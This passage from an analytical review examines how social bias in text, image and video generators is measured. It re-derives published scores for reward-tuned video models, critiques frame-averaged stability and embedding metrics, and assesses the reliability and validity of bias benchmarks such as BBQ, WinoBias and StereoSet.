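Here *P* is the group's share and *k* is the number of groups. Cai and colleagues give *k* as seven, but their published scores don't fit that number. For VideoCrafter-2, two groups never appeared and have no score. The shares of the other five add up to 1, so with *k* = 7 their scores would add up to 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29. They actually add up to zero, which means the calculation used *k* = 5 and counted only the groups that appeared.

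T2V-Turbo, a tuned model based on VideoCrafter-2, produced only four groups, and its scores add up to zero with *k* = 4. The published score for White people fell from 0.6905 to 0.6381, and Cai and colleagues describe this as a reduction in White dominance. Adding back the right baselines gives a different result:

before tuning: 0.6905 + 1/5 = 0.8905, or 374 of 420 videos

after tuning: 0.6381 + 1/4 = 0.8881, or 373 of 420 videos

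White people appeared in about 89 percent of the videos both times. The score improved almost entirely because Black people disappeared from the videos, which raised the baseline from 20 to 25 percent. Videos of Middle Eastern people rose from 19 to 43, while those of East Asian people fell from 21 to 3. This change is not visible in the published scores but appears after the same correction.

The problem affects the other comparisons too. The table gives the corrected White share for all eight models. The last four rows come from an experiment in which Cai and colleagues tuned a faster, distilled version of VideoCrafter-2 with three reward models (HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore). The share of men comes from the prompts that named an ethnic group, and the White share from the prompts that did not.

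| Model | Men | Published White score | Groups that appeared | Corrected White share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 74% | 0.769 | 5 | 96.9% |
| InstructVideo (ModelScope after tuning) | 76% | 0.783 | 5 | 98.3% |
| VideoCrafter-2 | 88% | 0.691 | 5 | 89.0% |
| T2V-Turbo (VideoCrafter-2 after tuning) | 92% | 0.638 | 4 | 88.8% |
| Distilled VideoCrafter-2 | 90% | 0.641 | 4 | 89.0% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% | 0.367 | 2 | 86.7% |
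| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% | 0.429 | 2 | 92.9% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% | 0.683 | 5 | 88.3% |

The correction reverses the direction of the change for two of the three reward models. With the correction, HPSv2.1 raises the White share by about four percentage points instead of reducing it substantially, and PickScore lowers the share slightly instead of raising it. Most of these changes are small compared with the labelling errors for ethnicity. The more certain finding is that all eight generators showed White people in at least 86 percent of the videos when the prompt did not specify ethnicity.

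The gender results don't depend on the number of ethnic groups, and they are much stronger. HPSv2.0 scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than pictures of women, and tuning with it raised the share of men. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored pictures of women slightly higher, and tuning with either one lowered the share of men. Cai and colleagues also built one reward model that favoured men and another that favoured women. Tuning with the first produced 98 percent men, compared with 65 percent for the second. Because the researchers chose each model's preference themselves, this is good evidence that a reward model's preference can change the gender balance.

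A reward model's preference is still a poor predictor of what the finished video model will generate. T2V-Turbo was trained with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models, and the share of men rose instead of falling. More than half of that increase may not come from the rewards, since the distilled version of VideoCrafter-2 already generated 90 percent men before Cai and colleagues tuned it.

The evidence that the bias began with human raters is weaker. In the data behind HPSv2.0, raters preferred men for 18 of 26 verbs, and in the data behind PickScore, they preferred women for 11 of 18 verbs. If raters had no overall preference, splits at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8 percent and 48 percent of the time, respectively.

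### Stability within a clip and the order of its frames

Cai and colleagues also measured whether a person's apparent gender and ethnicity stay the same during a video. Their Temporal Attribute Stability is the share of frames that carry the video's most common label. Suppose a classifier labels the 16 frames of two clips as woman (W) or man (M):

clip 1: W W W W W W W W W W W W M M M M

clip 2: W W W M W W W M W W W M W W W M

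Both clips have 12 frames labelled W, so both score 12/16 = 0.75. But in clip 1, a woman turns into a man near the end, or the camera cuts to someone else. In clip 2, the person's appearance flickers, or the classifier fails on every fourth frame. Shuffling the frames of clip 1 can produce clip 2 without changing the score, because the score depends only on how many frames have each label.

Averaged embeddings have the same limitation. If *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the embeddings of the frames, the Video Embedding Association Test uses

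(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) / *n*

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a clip has the same average embedding whether its frames are played forwards, backwards or in random order. Neither measure reflects the order of events. Counting label changes between neighbouring frames can at least distinguish the two clips, since clip 1 has one change out of a possible 15 and clip 2 has seven.

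Preference tuning made the labels more stable. With the HPSv2.1 reward model, average stability for ethnicity rose from 0.890 to 0.963, and the share of videos with perfect stability rose from 57 to 83 percent. For gender, average stability rose from 0.976 to between 0.988 and 0.997, depending on the reward model. Cai and colleagues conclude that tuning can make bias more persistent.

Stability and bias are separate properties. Tuning with HPSv2.1 lowered the share of men from 90 to 61 percent and made gender more stable from frame to frame. Viewers normally want a character to remain the same person, so greater stability is usually an improvement, whoever the character is. Sharper pictures could also raise the stability score by reducing classifier errors, without changing anyone's appearance. If a classifier mislabelled 2 percent of frames at random, only 0.98¹⁶, or about 72 percent, of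 perfectly consistent 16-frame videos would get a perfect score.

### The text encoder as a suspected source

Labelling one frame at a time works badly when people leave the scene or stand in the background. *FAIRT2V* therefore has Gemini 2.5 Flash examine a clip's frames together and answer whether it contains a woman, a man or both. This accounts for people missing from individual frames but ignores their roles. If a male doctor examines a female patient, the answer is "both" and the clip counts once for each gender, so a hundred such clips would look perfectly balanced even though every doctor was a man.

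The paper's main claim concerns the cause of gender bias in Open-Sora, an open video generator unrelated to OpenAI's product. Its score for the text encoder works as follows:

1. CLIP's text encoder converts neutral, male and female versions of each prompt into embeddings, for example "a nurse", "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" doing the same activity.
2. For each of 16 occupations, the difference between the male and female embeddings gives a gender direction.
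3. A weighted average combines these directions, giving more weight to occupations whose neutral prompt is clearly closer to one gender.
4. The score is the component of the neutral prompt's embedding along this average direction.

The researchers computed the score for all 16 occupations but compared it with finished videos for only four. CEOs and doctors leaned male in the encoder and were mostly men in the videos, while nurses and teachers leaned female and were mostly women. If the encoder scores were unrelated to the videos, all four directions would still match by chance one time in 16. Generating videos for the other 12 occupations would be a simple and much stronger test.

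Besides this correlation, the paper reports an intervention that moves the prompt's embedding towards a neutral point between the male and female versions during the early denoising steps, then restores the original embedding. Each denoising step refines the whole clip rather than a few seconds of it, and the first steps largely determine who appears.

The published results give the distance from an even gender split as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for an even split and about 0.216 when everyone has the same gender. The table converts the divergences based on human labels into the approximate share of the more common gender, using 60 videos per occupation.

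| Occupation | Divergence before | More common gender | Divergence after | More common gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.216 | 100% | 0.045 | 78% |
| Doctor | 0.153 | 96% | 0.017 | 68% |
| Nurse | 0.192 | 99% | 0.023 | 71% |
| Teacher | 0.009 | 63% | 0.007 | 62% |

The divergence has no sign, so it can't show whether an edit left most nurses female or made most of them male.

This is good evidence that the text embedding can control gender, but it doesn't establish that the encoder is the main source of the skew. Asking for "a female CEO" also reliably produces women, but that doesn't show that the word "CEO" caused the model to draw men. Even if the denoising network itself had learned to draw CEOs as men, a large enough change to the text embedding could still override that tendency.

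Open-Sora has a second text encoder, T5, which the score does not cover. Editing CLIP's embedding alone reduced the average divergence for CEOs and doctors from 0.121 to 0.025, but editing both encoders' embeddings left it at 0.122. The paper attributes this to overcorrection through T5. If so, T5 also has a large influence on gender, and a score based on CLIP alone can't measure how much of the original skew came from each encoder.

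Cai and colleagues suggest instead that the skew towards men came from the image generators on which developers had built the video models. Among 469,153 gender-labelled training videos for their 42 verbs, slightly more showed women than men, yet ModelScope and VideoCrafter-2 drew mostly men. Their explanation is plausible, although the labelled videos may differ from the rest of the training data. A researcher could compare the two explanations by training the same denoising network with two different text encoders, then training two different networks with the same encoder, and seeing which change affects the gender balance more.

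### Photos, storyboards and comics

A picture story can show roles and consequences, and it takes fewer resources to generate than video. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares photos, storyboards and four-panel comics made from the same descriptions. Each description mentions two people and leaves open which of them did what. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab, and one of them struggles with the app. The researchers labelled each result as biased if it followed the stereotype, counter-biased if it reversed the stereotype and neutral if it did not show who did what.

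They used 70 prompts in English and 70 in Korean. The table averages the results for four commercial generators, two from OpenAI and two from Google, over both languages. The last column leaves out the neutral results.

| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased share of results that took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
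| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypical interpretations. Comics contained more stereotypes than photos, but they also contained many more reversals. Among results that showed either a stereotype or a reversal, the share showing a stereotype fell from photo to comic for every combination of commercial model and language. In English comics, that share averaged about 51 percent, close to chance. The generators were more likely to give someone the unflattering role in a comic than in a photo, but when they did, they were no more likely to give it to the stereotyped person.

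Both figures are useful. Readers of 100 comics would see 44 stereotypes, compared with 26 in 100 photos, and an image that reverses a stereotype may not undo the effect of one that repeats it. Developers, however, also need to know why the counts differ. A photo can show two people holding a phone, while a comic about someone who struggles with an app almost has to show which person struggles. A comparison of formats should therefore report how often the output gives a role to one person separately from how often that choice fits the stereotype.

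Two open generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, had very few biased results, and about 94 percent of their pictures were neutral. This was mainly because they followed the prompts poorly, so the low count of stereotypes isn't evidence that they are fair.

The comics also contained differences that these labels don't capture. When a truck driver failed to help at a church fundraiser, the pictures showed confusion and incompetence. When an optometrist failed, the reason given was a busy schedule. The two stories would look the same in a count of failures, but only the optometrist has an excuse. Similarly, stories about dependence showed a blind person getting help with everyday tasks, but a female nurse relying emotionally on a man.

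Some comics ended with a moral, as when an unfriendly Christian neighbour made peace with a Buddhist one. These endings soften the story but leave the stereotyped role in place. A single label for the whole comic can't show how its beginning and end differ.

Reading these stories takes people a long time, and automation is not yet a good substitute. Gemini 3.5 Flash's labels matched the human labels for only 69.5 percent of the commercial models' pictures. Park and colleagues checked agreement between human labels on 390 pictures and found a kappa of 0.98, so the human labels seem consistent.

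They also made 24 videos with Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, using three descriptions. Overall, 14 videos followed the stereotype and ten reversed it, a split that chance could easily produce. The results for each description were much more consistent:

| Description | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Younger candidate has more ideas than older one | 4 of 4 biased | 3 of 4 biased |
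| Blind person depends on others more than nurse | 0 of 4 biased | 1 of 4 biased |
| Truck driver is less competent than optometrist | 4 of 4 biased | 2 of 4 biased |

Sora's even split for the truck driver may be due to the order in which the prompts named the two people. Both biased videos came from prompts that named the optometrist first, and both reversals came from prompts that named the truck driver first. The prompts described the helpful person before the unhelpful one, so Sora may have matched the people to the descriptions in order. One version of the prompt said that the order did not matter. Four videos are too few to be sure, but a tester who used only one order could have mistaken an effect of order for a stereotype.

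Sound also contributed. In one Veo video, canned laughter followed the truck driver's failure. The same laughter before the failure, or after the optometrist's joke, would mean something else, so a tester has to record both the sound and its place in the sequence.

### How an early difference carries through a conversation

In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the input for the next one. A name in the first message can therefore affect the fifth answer directly, because it is still in the input, or indirectly, by changing an earlier answer. Tonneau and colleagues used earlier conversations as one of their cues to a user's race, but they studied how the cue affected advice, not how a gap develops over several turns.

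Suppose a chatbot gives a safety warning in 30 percent of its first answers about a Moroccan and 20 percent of those about a Spaniard. In the second answer it pays no attention to nationality. It repeats a warning 80 percent of the time if it has already given one, and adds a new warning 10 percent of the time if it has not. The rates for the second answer are

Moroccan: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

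Spaniard: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

The second answer still has a gap of seven percentage points, although it depends only on the first answer. If the same pattern continues, each gap is 0.7 times the previous one, so the third answer has a gap of about five points. If the gap shrinks more slowly than this, or grows, then nationality also affects the later answers directly.

To separate the two effects, a tester can run the conversation in two ways. In the first, the model writes all its own answers, so the gap at each turn includes anything carried over from earlier turns. In the second, the tester gives the model the same history, including the first answer, and changes only the nationality. In the example, the gap in the second answer would then be zero. If it were still three points, all three would be a direct effect.

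The user's messages can be scripted or written by a second language model. A script keeps the questions the same in both conversations, which makes the replies easier to compare, but a scripted question may not fit what the chatbot has just written. A second model playing the user can respond naturally, but it may itself react differently to a Moroccan and a Spaniard, and the tester could mistake its bias for the chatbot's. A reasonable compromise is to use the script for the main comparison and simulated users to find conversations worth testing.

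Counting warnings over a whole conversation would also not show when they appeared. If both nationalities get a warning in 60 percent of conversations, but one usually gets it in the first answer and the other only after the user mentions feeling unsafe, the totals are equal despite the difference in treatment. The tester should record the turn of the first warning and what came just before it.

### What an order-sensitive measure would need

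A measure of order has to give a different result when the same moments appear in a different sequence. For embeddings, a small change to the average is enough. Instead of adding the two halves of a clip, a researcher can subtract the first from the second:

change = average of the later frames − average of the earlier frames

Suppose a woman's story goes from success to failure and a man's from failure to success. Simplified pleasantness scores for four frames might be 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 for her and −0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2 for him. Both average zero, so the usual test finds no difference, but the change from the first two frames to the last two is −0.4 for her and +0.4 for him. Measuring the change also cancels out the effect of scenery that stays the same throughout, and it should reduce the effect of work clothes, which influenced the doctors' scores.

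This would capture a general rise or fall but not who caused it. An encoder that processes one frame at a time may be unable to tell giving a tool from taking it, since both can include a frame with two hands on the handle. To measure roles, the researcher needs a record of each event's time, actor, action and any recipient. An annotator or tracking software also has to follow each person through the clip, so that a woman who leaves and returns counts as the same woman.

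With such a record, the test can be simple. A researcher could generate 100 videos from the prompt "Two doctors, a man and a woman, discuss a patient". If each doctor speaks for half the time, a count of speaking time finds no bias, but the man might still speak first in 70 of the videos. That would happen by chance less than one time in 10,000 if both were equally likely to start. Half of the prompts should name the woman first, because the generator might let the first-named person begin. To check the measure, the researcher can shuffle the order of speakers within each video, which should bring the man's share of first turns back to about 50 percent.

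A vision-language model could produce the record of events, but a tester would first have to confirm that it uses the order of the frames. The tester could give it each clip forwards and in reverse, and ask who handed the tool to whom. If the answers don't change, they are probably based on what the people look like, and could contain the stereotype under study.

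## Whether the measures agree and what they predict

The same model can show no bias on one test and a strong bias on another. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten tests of gender bias about occupations to the same ten models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.00 on a version of BBQ, which means no measured bias. When it wrote descriptions of people with various jobs, it scored +0.65, a strong lean towards stereotypes.

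A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated or reworded. If a model seems to prefer men when the prompt uses "hire" but not when it uses "recruit", the test is unreliable. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A test of racial bias that uses names lacks construct validity if the model is actually reacting to the income the names suggest. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict how models behave in use. A word association test would have predictive validity if the models that linked men and careers most strongly also rejected women's job applications most often.

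### How much rewording changes the result

Small changes of wording greatly changed the bias measured in older models. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) edited test sentences without changing their meaning, and the effect on measured bias ranged from an 81 percent reduction to a 162 percent increase. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), a minor edit to the prompt lowered one model's bias score from 0.80 to 0.19, although the possible answers stayed the same.

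BBQ looks more stable, at least on average. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite BBQ's stories, for example with synonyms, in a formal style or in African American English, and then tested nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Overall accuracy never changed by more than 1.76 percent of its original value, but accuracy in individual categories changed more. When the rewriting switched sentences between active and passive, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell by 7.34 percent on questions about disability and rose by 3.1 percent on those about sexual orientation.

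That example may exaggerate the effect of wording alone. Human annotators judged only 43 percent of the active–passive rewrites that passed an automatic quality filter to be acceptable, and some of the others may have changed the meaning. Accuracy can also stay the same while bias changes, because a model can replace stereotyped mistakes with an equal number of mistakes in the other direction.

Consistent answers don't prove that a model is fair. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tried 54 wordings of prompts that made models choose between two groups. Asking the models to reason step by step made their preferences more consistent across wordings, but also stronger.

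### Flawed pairs in stereotype tests

Some tests have problems that rewording cannot fix. Blodgett and colleagues (2021) found inconsistencies in the item framing and data collection of stereotype test sets, according to *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022).

A StereoSet item can miss a stereotype because it does not compare one group with another. One item tests whether a model gives a higher probability to "The Iranian man might be a terrorist individual" than to the same sentence with "hardworking" in place of "terrorist". If a model gives "terrorist" a probability of 0.002 and "hardworking" 0.003, StereoSet records no stereotype. But the same model might give "terrorist" a probability of only 0.0001 after "The Norwegian man", which would make the word 20 times as likely for the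 Iranian.

CrowS-Pairs, a similar test, changes the group and keeps the rest of the sentence. This works only if the two groups make a sensible comparison. In one pair, the sentences describe people from the Middle East and people from Canada as smelling strongly of perfume. It is unclear why Canadians are the right comparison, or how harmful the claim is. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared internal measures with bias in a task that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly with that bias than some other measures did, and the paper suggests that the flaws Blodgett and colleagues found could explain this.

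In the BOLD benchmark, models continue sentences from Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues found that some of its sentences about religion were already toxic or stereotyped, so a hostile continuation could come from the prompt rather than the model. Removing these sentences changed the correlation between one internal measure and the sentiment of the continuations from −0.42 to 0.11.

### Internal measures and behaviour in older models

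Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether the Word Embedding Association Test predicts how a system behaves. They trained word embeddings and made them more or less biased by rebalancing the training sentences or by moving pairs of words closer together or further apart. They then used each version in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", and in systems that detect hate speech. If the test predicted behaviour, more biased embeddings would lead to larger gaps in errors between groups.

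That happened only in a few conditions. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate with embeddings made with word2vec and absent with those made with fastText. For hate speech, no relationship held consistently in English or Spanish. The embedding method also affected which group was worse off before any changes. With fastText, the English detector's precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hateful) was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower.

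The internal and task-based measures disagreed partly because they measured different things. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the tasks, the correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Embeddings with an association score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1 scores on the pronoun task. Conversely, in *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when the internal measure used different sentences from the task.

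Cao and colleagues tested 19 language models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation. They compared two internal measures of bias with four task-based measures of toxicity or sentiment, separately for gender, race and religion. Only 11 of the 24 correlations were positive, about as many as expected by chance. When they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one internal measure with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. For race, the correlation stayed at 0.41.

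These correlations also don't reflect the direction of bias, because Cao and colleagues calculated how much each model's scores varied between groups. A model that is hostile to women gets the same result as one that is equally hostile to men, so a high correlation doesn't mean that both measures find bias against the same group.

### Associations and decisions in newer models

Evidence on whether the measures agree in newer language models is mixed, and the closest tests compare slightly different things. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often models linked each of 40 occupations with "he" than with "she", first from next-token probabilities and then from answers to a prompt. It used the same sentences and formula for both measures. In versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral, the correlation between the two measures was at least 0.94.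 In a similar test with BBQ questions, it was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

This is good evidence that probabilities can predict which occupations a model will stereotype when the task stays almost the same. It is weaker evidence about the size of the bias, because prompting reduced Llama 3 70B's average skew from 22 to 10 percent. The published table also lists identical prompted results for two models, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

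*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared two less closely related tasks in eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models divided 100 points between high- and low-status backgrounds for a Chilean surname, and scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid with only the surname changed. Gemini gave surnames associated with the Chilean elite 62 more high-status points than common surnames, but the difference in its applicant scores was practically zero. In four other models, the difference in applicant scores was also too small to matter by a standard set in advance.

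Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.59 to 0.79, so Gemini's result is more informative than the correlation. The applications contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and most prompts specified how to weigh them. This left little room for surnames to affect decisions, and they might have more influence if the request were vaguer. The associations came from prompts rather than activations, so the experiment does not test whether a probe or an embedding predicts decisions.

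The result seems to conflict with the word association task by Bai and colleagues, which *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as predictive of models' decisions. But Bai and colleagues had models assign two people to two roles with little other information, and an association is more likely to affect a decision under those conditions.

### Ten tests on the same ten models

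Guey and colleagues examined whether different tests of behaviour agree. They rebuilt ten published or new tests, applied them to the same models and converted the results to a common scale. A positive score means the model followed the stereotype or favoured men, and a negative score means it favoured women. BBQ and one other test were almost useless for comparison because the models nearly always gave neutral answers. The table shows the five tests whose scores kept the same direction in at least 95 percent of resampled question sets.

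| Test | What the model does | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes a person | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Rates opinions about work | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |

The models followed gender stereotypes in descriptions and pronouns but favoured women when they had to choose whom to hire. A developer who corrected the hiring result by pushing a model towards men could therefore make its descriptions worse. In a similar test of social class, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions.

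The tests did not agree on which models were most biased. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, was 0.07, while random rankings averaged 0.12. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. However, unreliable tests would disagree even if they measured the same thing:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

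Split-half reliability, which measures how closely two halves of a test's questions agree in ranking the models, was 0.57 for WinoBias and 0.11 for BiasLab. Even if the two tests measured the same bias, the expected correlation between their results would be only √(0.57 × 0.11), or about 0.25.

Guey and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by adding six weaker models, which differ more from one another. Reliability rose to 0.71 for Marked Personas and 0.22 for BiasLab, but the rankings still did not agree. With these reliabilities, the expected correlation between the two tests is still at most 0.40, so the explanation remains possible. The opposite directions in the table are better evidence that the tests measure different behaviour.

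The claim that eight tests detected bias also calls for caution, because it rests on the average of the models' absolute scores. Absolute scores cannot be negative, so random errors alone would put their average above zero. One of the eight tests, on high-stakes yes-or-no decisions, had an average signed score of 0.00.

The researchers estimate that Marked Personas would need about 248 prompts instead of 40 to reach a reliability of 0.8, and the hiring test would need 38 instead of 12. Until the tests are that reliable, a slightly better bias score is not a good reason to choose one leading model over another.

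### Bedtime stories and artificial tests

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared artificial tests, which they call "trick tests", with tasks that people might give a chatbot. The artificial tests used the WinoBias pronoun sentences and next-word probabilities after phrases like "accountant is". The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a short profile of an accountant who uses a product, and an exercise for English learners. Each task covered 40 occupations.

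Three scores were calculated. If *m* is the share of men in an occupation and *f* the share of women, neutrality is the average of |*m* − *f*| over all occupations, and skew is the average of *m* − *f*. The stereotype score compares results that fit the usual stereotype with results that reverse it. If 90 percent of engineers and 10 percent of nurses are men, neutrality is 0.8, where 0 would be an even split, but skew is 0 because the two occupations cancel out.

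Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model looked least biased on all three scores in the artificial tests. In the realistic tasks, it was least biased in two of nine comparisons, and a model picked at random would be least biased in three on average. The artificial tests and realistic tasks similarly failed to agree for four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM.

The study tested seven models, too few to rule out a moderate link between scores on pronoun sentences and on realistic tasks. Those models have all been superseded, and the prompts did not come from real users. Still, the study gives a developer no reason to choose a storytelling model by its score on pronoun sentences. Scores on the realistic tasks did not agree well with each other either, so a good score on bedtime stories may not predict a good score on language exercises.

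### Applying EcoLevels to Claude Sonnet 4

*Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) proposes EcoLevels, a framework for choosing bias tests and interpreting conflicts between their results, which sorts tests into three levels. Association tests look for links between words or ideas, such as "surgeon" and "he". Task-dependent decision tests have the model make a defined choice, such as which student needs help with mathematics. Naturalistic output tests examine what a model writes in response to requests like those of real users.

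The researcher first writes a narrow question and decides what kind of conclusion the study should support, then chooses the tests that best fit both. Morehouse and colleagues list 24 tests of gender bias. To study whether models link occupations with a gender, they narrow the list to 12 association tests and choose two that let the researcher control the occupations. To study whether models disadvantage job candidates, they start from seven tests of naturalistic output and choose ones that involve interview answers, cover letters and résumés.

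When two results conflict, EcoLevels directs researchers to look for the conditions under which the bias appears. For Claude Sonnet 4, the first hypothesis is that it avoids stereotypes when it can decline to answer, as it can on BBQ.

Marcuzzi and colleagues tested this condition on other models. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B could decline to choose between two answers to BBQ questions about gender, it did so 98 percent of the time. Without that option, it chose the stereotyped answer about 61 percent of the time. This preference almost disappeared when the researchers asked about one answer at a time. Across the models they tested, asking about the answers separately or side by side made no difference when the text contained enough information to answer.

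They argue that a neutral option barely changes the preferences in the remaining answers. Their own BBQ results do not fit this well, because the preference shrank by more than five percentage points in nine of ten models. But those models declined to choose so often that these figures are based on few answers.

EcoLevels offers a reasonable way to decide which measure to rely on for Claude Sonnet 4. A company that wants the model to answer questions with an "unknown" option can give some weight to the BBQ score. A publisher that wants stories should rely on the descriptions and then test stories, as StereoTales does. The framework also suggests an experiment in which the model is asked for the same descriptions with and without permission to leave gender unstated. If the model has that permission and the characters whose gender it still states remain stereotyped, declining to answer is only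 part of the explanation.

The ability to decline cannot explain the hiring results, because the other models in those tests had to choose, and they favoured women. Morehouse and colleagues suggest that developers train models more heavily on sensitive subjects like hiring. They predict that results on such tests will vary more between models, and that naturalistic output will usually vary most. Guey and colleagues' published scores support only part of this prediction. The standard deviation between models was about 0.33 for hiring, 0.24 for pronouns and 0.16 for descriptions of people.

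EcoLevels also predicts that tests at the same level will agree better with each other than with tests at other levels. The three writing tasks in the study by Lum and colleagues are all at the naturalistic output level, yet their results agreed poorly. The levels are therefore more useful for choosing a test than for predicting the results of other tests. A third prediction, that association tests will match real employment statistics most closely, fits the strong correlation between GloVe's word embeddings and women's share of jobs.

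### Text, images and video compared

The same questions about reliability and validity apply to pictures and videos, but testers face different difficulties with each kind of output.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers vary | Names, dialect, résumé details, wording and answer format | Starting noise, job, scene and wording | Starting noise, job or action, and the order in which the prompt names people |
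| Who labels the output | Often nobody, because the answer is a yes, a no or a probability; language models label most stories | Classifiers, vision-language models or people, mostly from appearance | Vision-language models for single frames or whole clips; people for smaller samples |
| Usual baseline | Identical treatment for decisions; other groups' stories or human writing for fiction | Equal shares, labour statistics or training data | Equal shares or labour statistics |
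| Validation | Repeated and reworded prompts, planted biases and comparisons between tests | Human checks of labels, corrections for classifier errors and comparisons between wordings | Human checks of labels and of the direction of association scores |

The association test is the clearest example of one measure used on word embeddings, images and videos. The association between flowers and pleasantness had an effect size of about 1.5 in GloVe's word embeddings, Stable Diffusion's images and Sora's videos, though equal effect sizes do not mean equal bias. The association between men and careers was much larger in GloVe than in Stable Diffusion's images.

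Even that contrast cannot show that pictures are less stereotyped than text, because the experiments used different models and examples, and CLIP scored the pictures and videos. Park and colleagues' comparison of photos, comics and videos is closer to a fair test, because people applied the same labels to outputs from the same descriptions. But it included only 24 videos and no written stories.

A stronger comparison would give the same 40 occupations to a text, an image and a video model, and have the same people label the results against one baseline. It would also need to report how often the output shows a gender at all. If a text model writes 100 stories about engineers, leaves gender out of 60 and makes the engineer a man in 36 of the other 40, then 90 percent of the gendered engineers are men. An image generator that draws 90 men and 10 women has the same split, but the engineer is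 a man in 90 of its 100 pictures and in 36 of the 100 stories.
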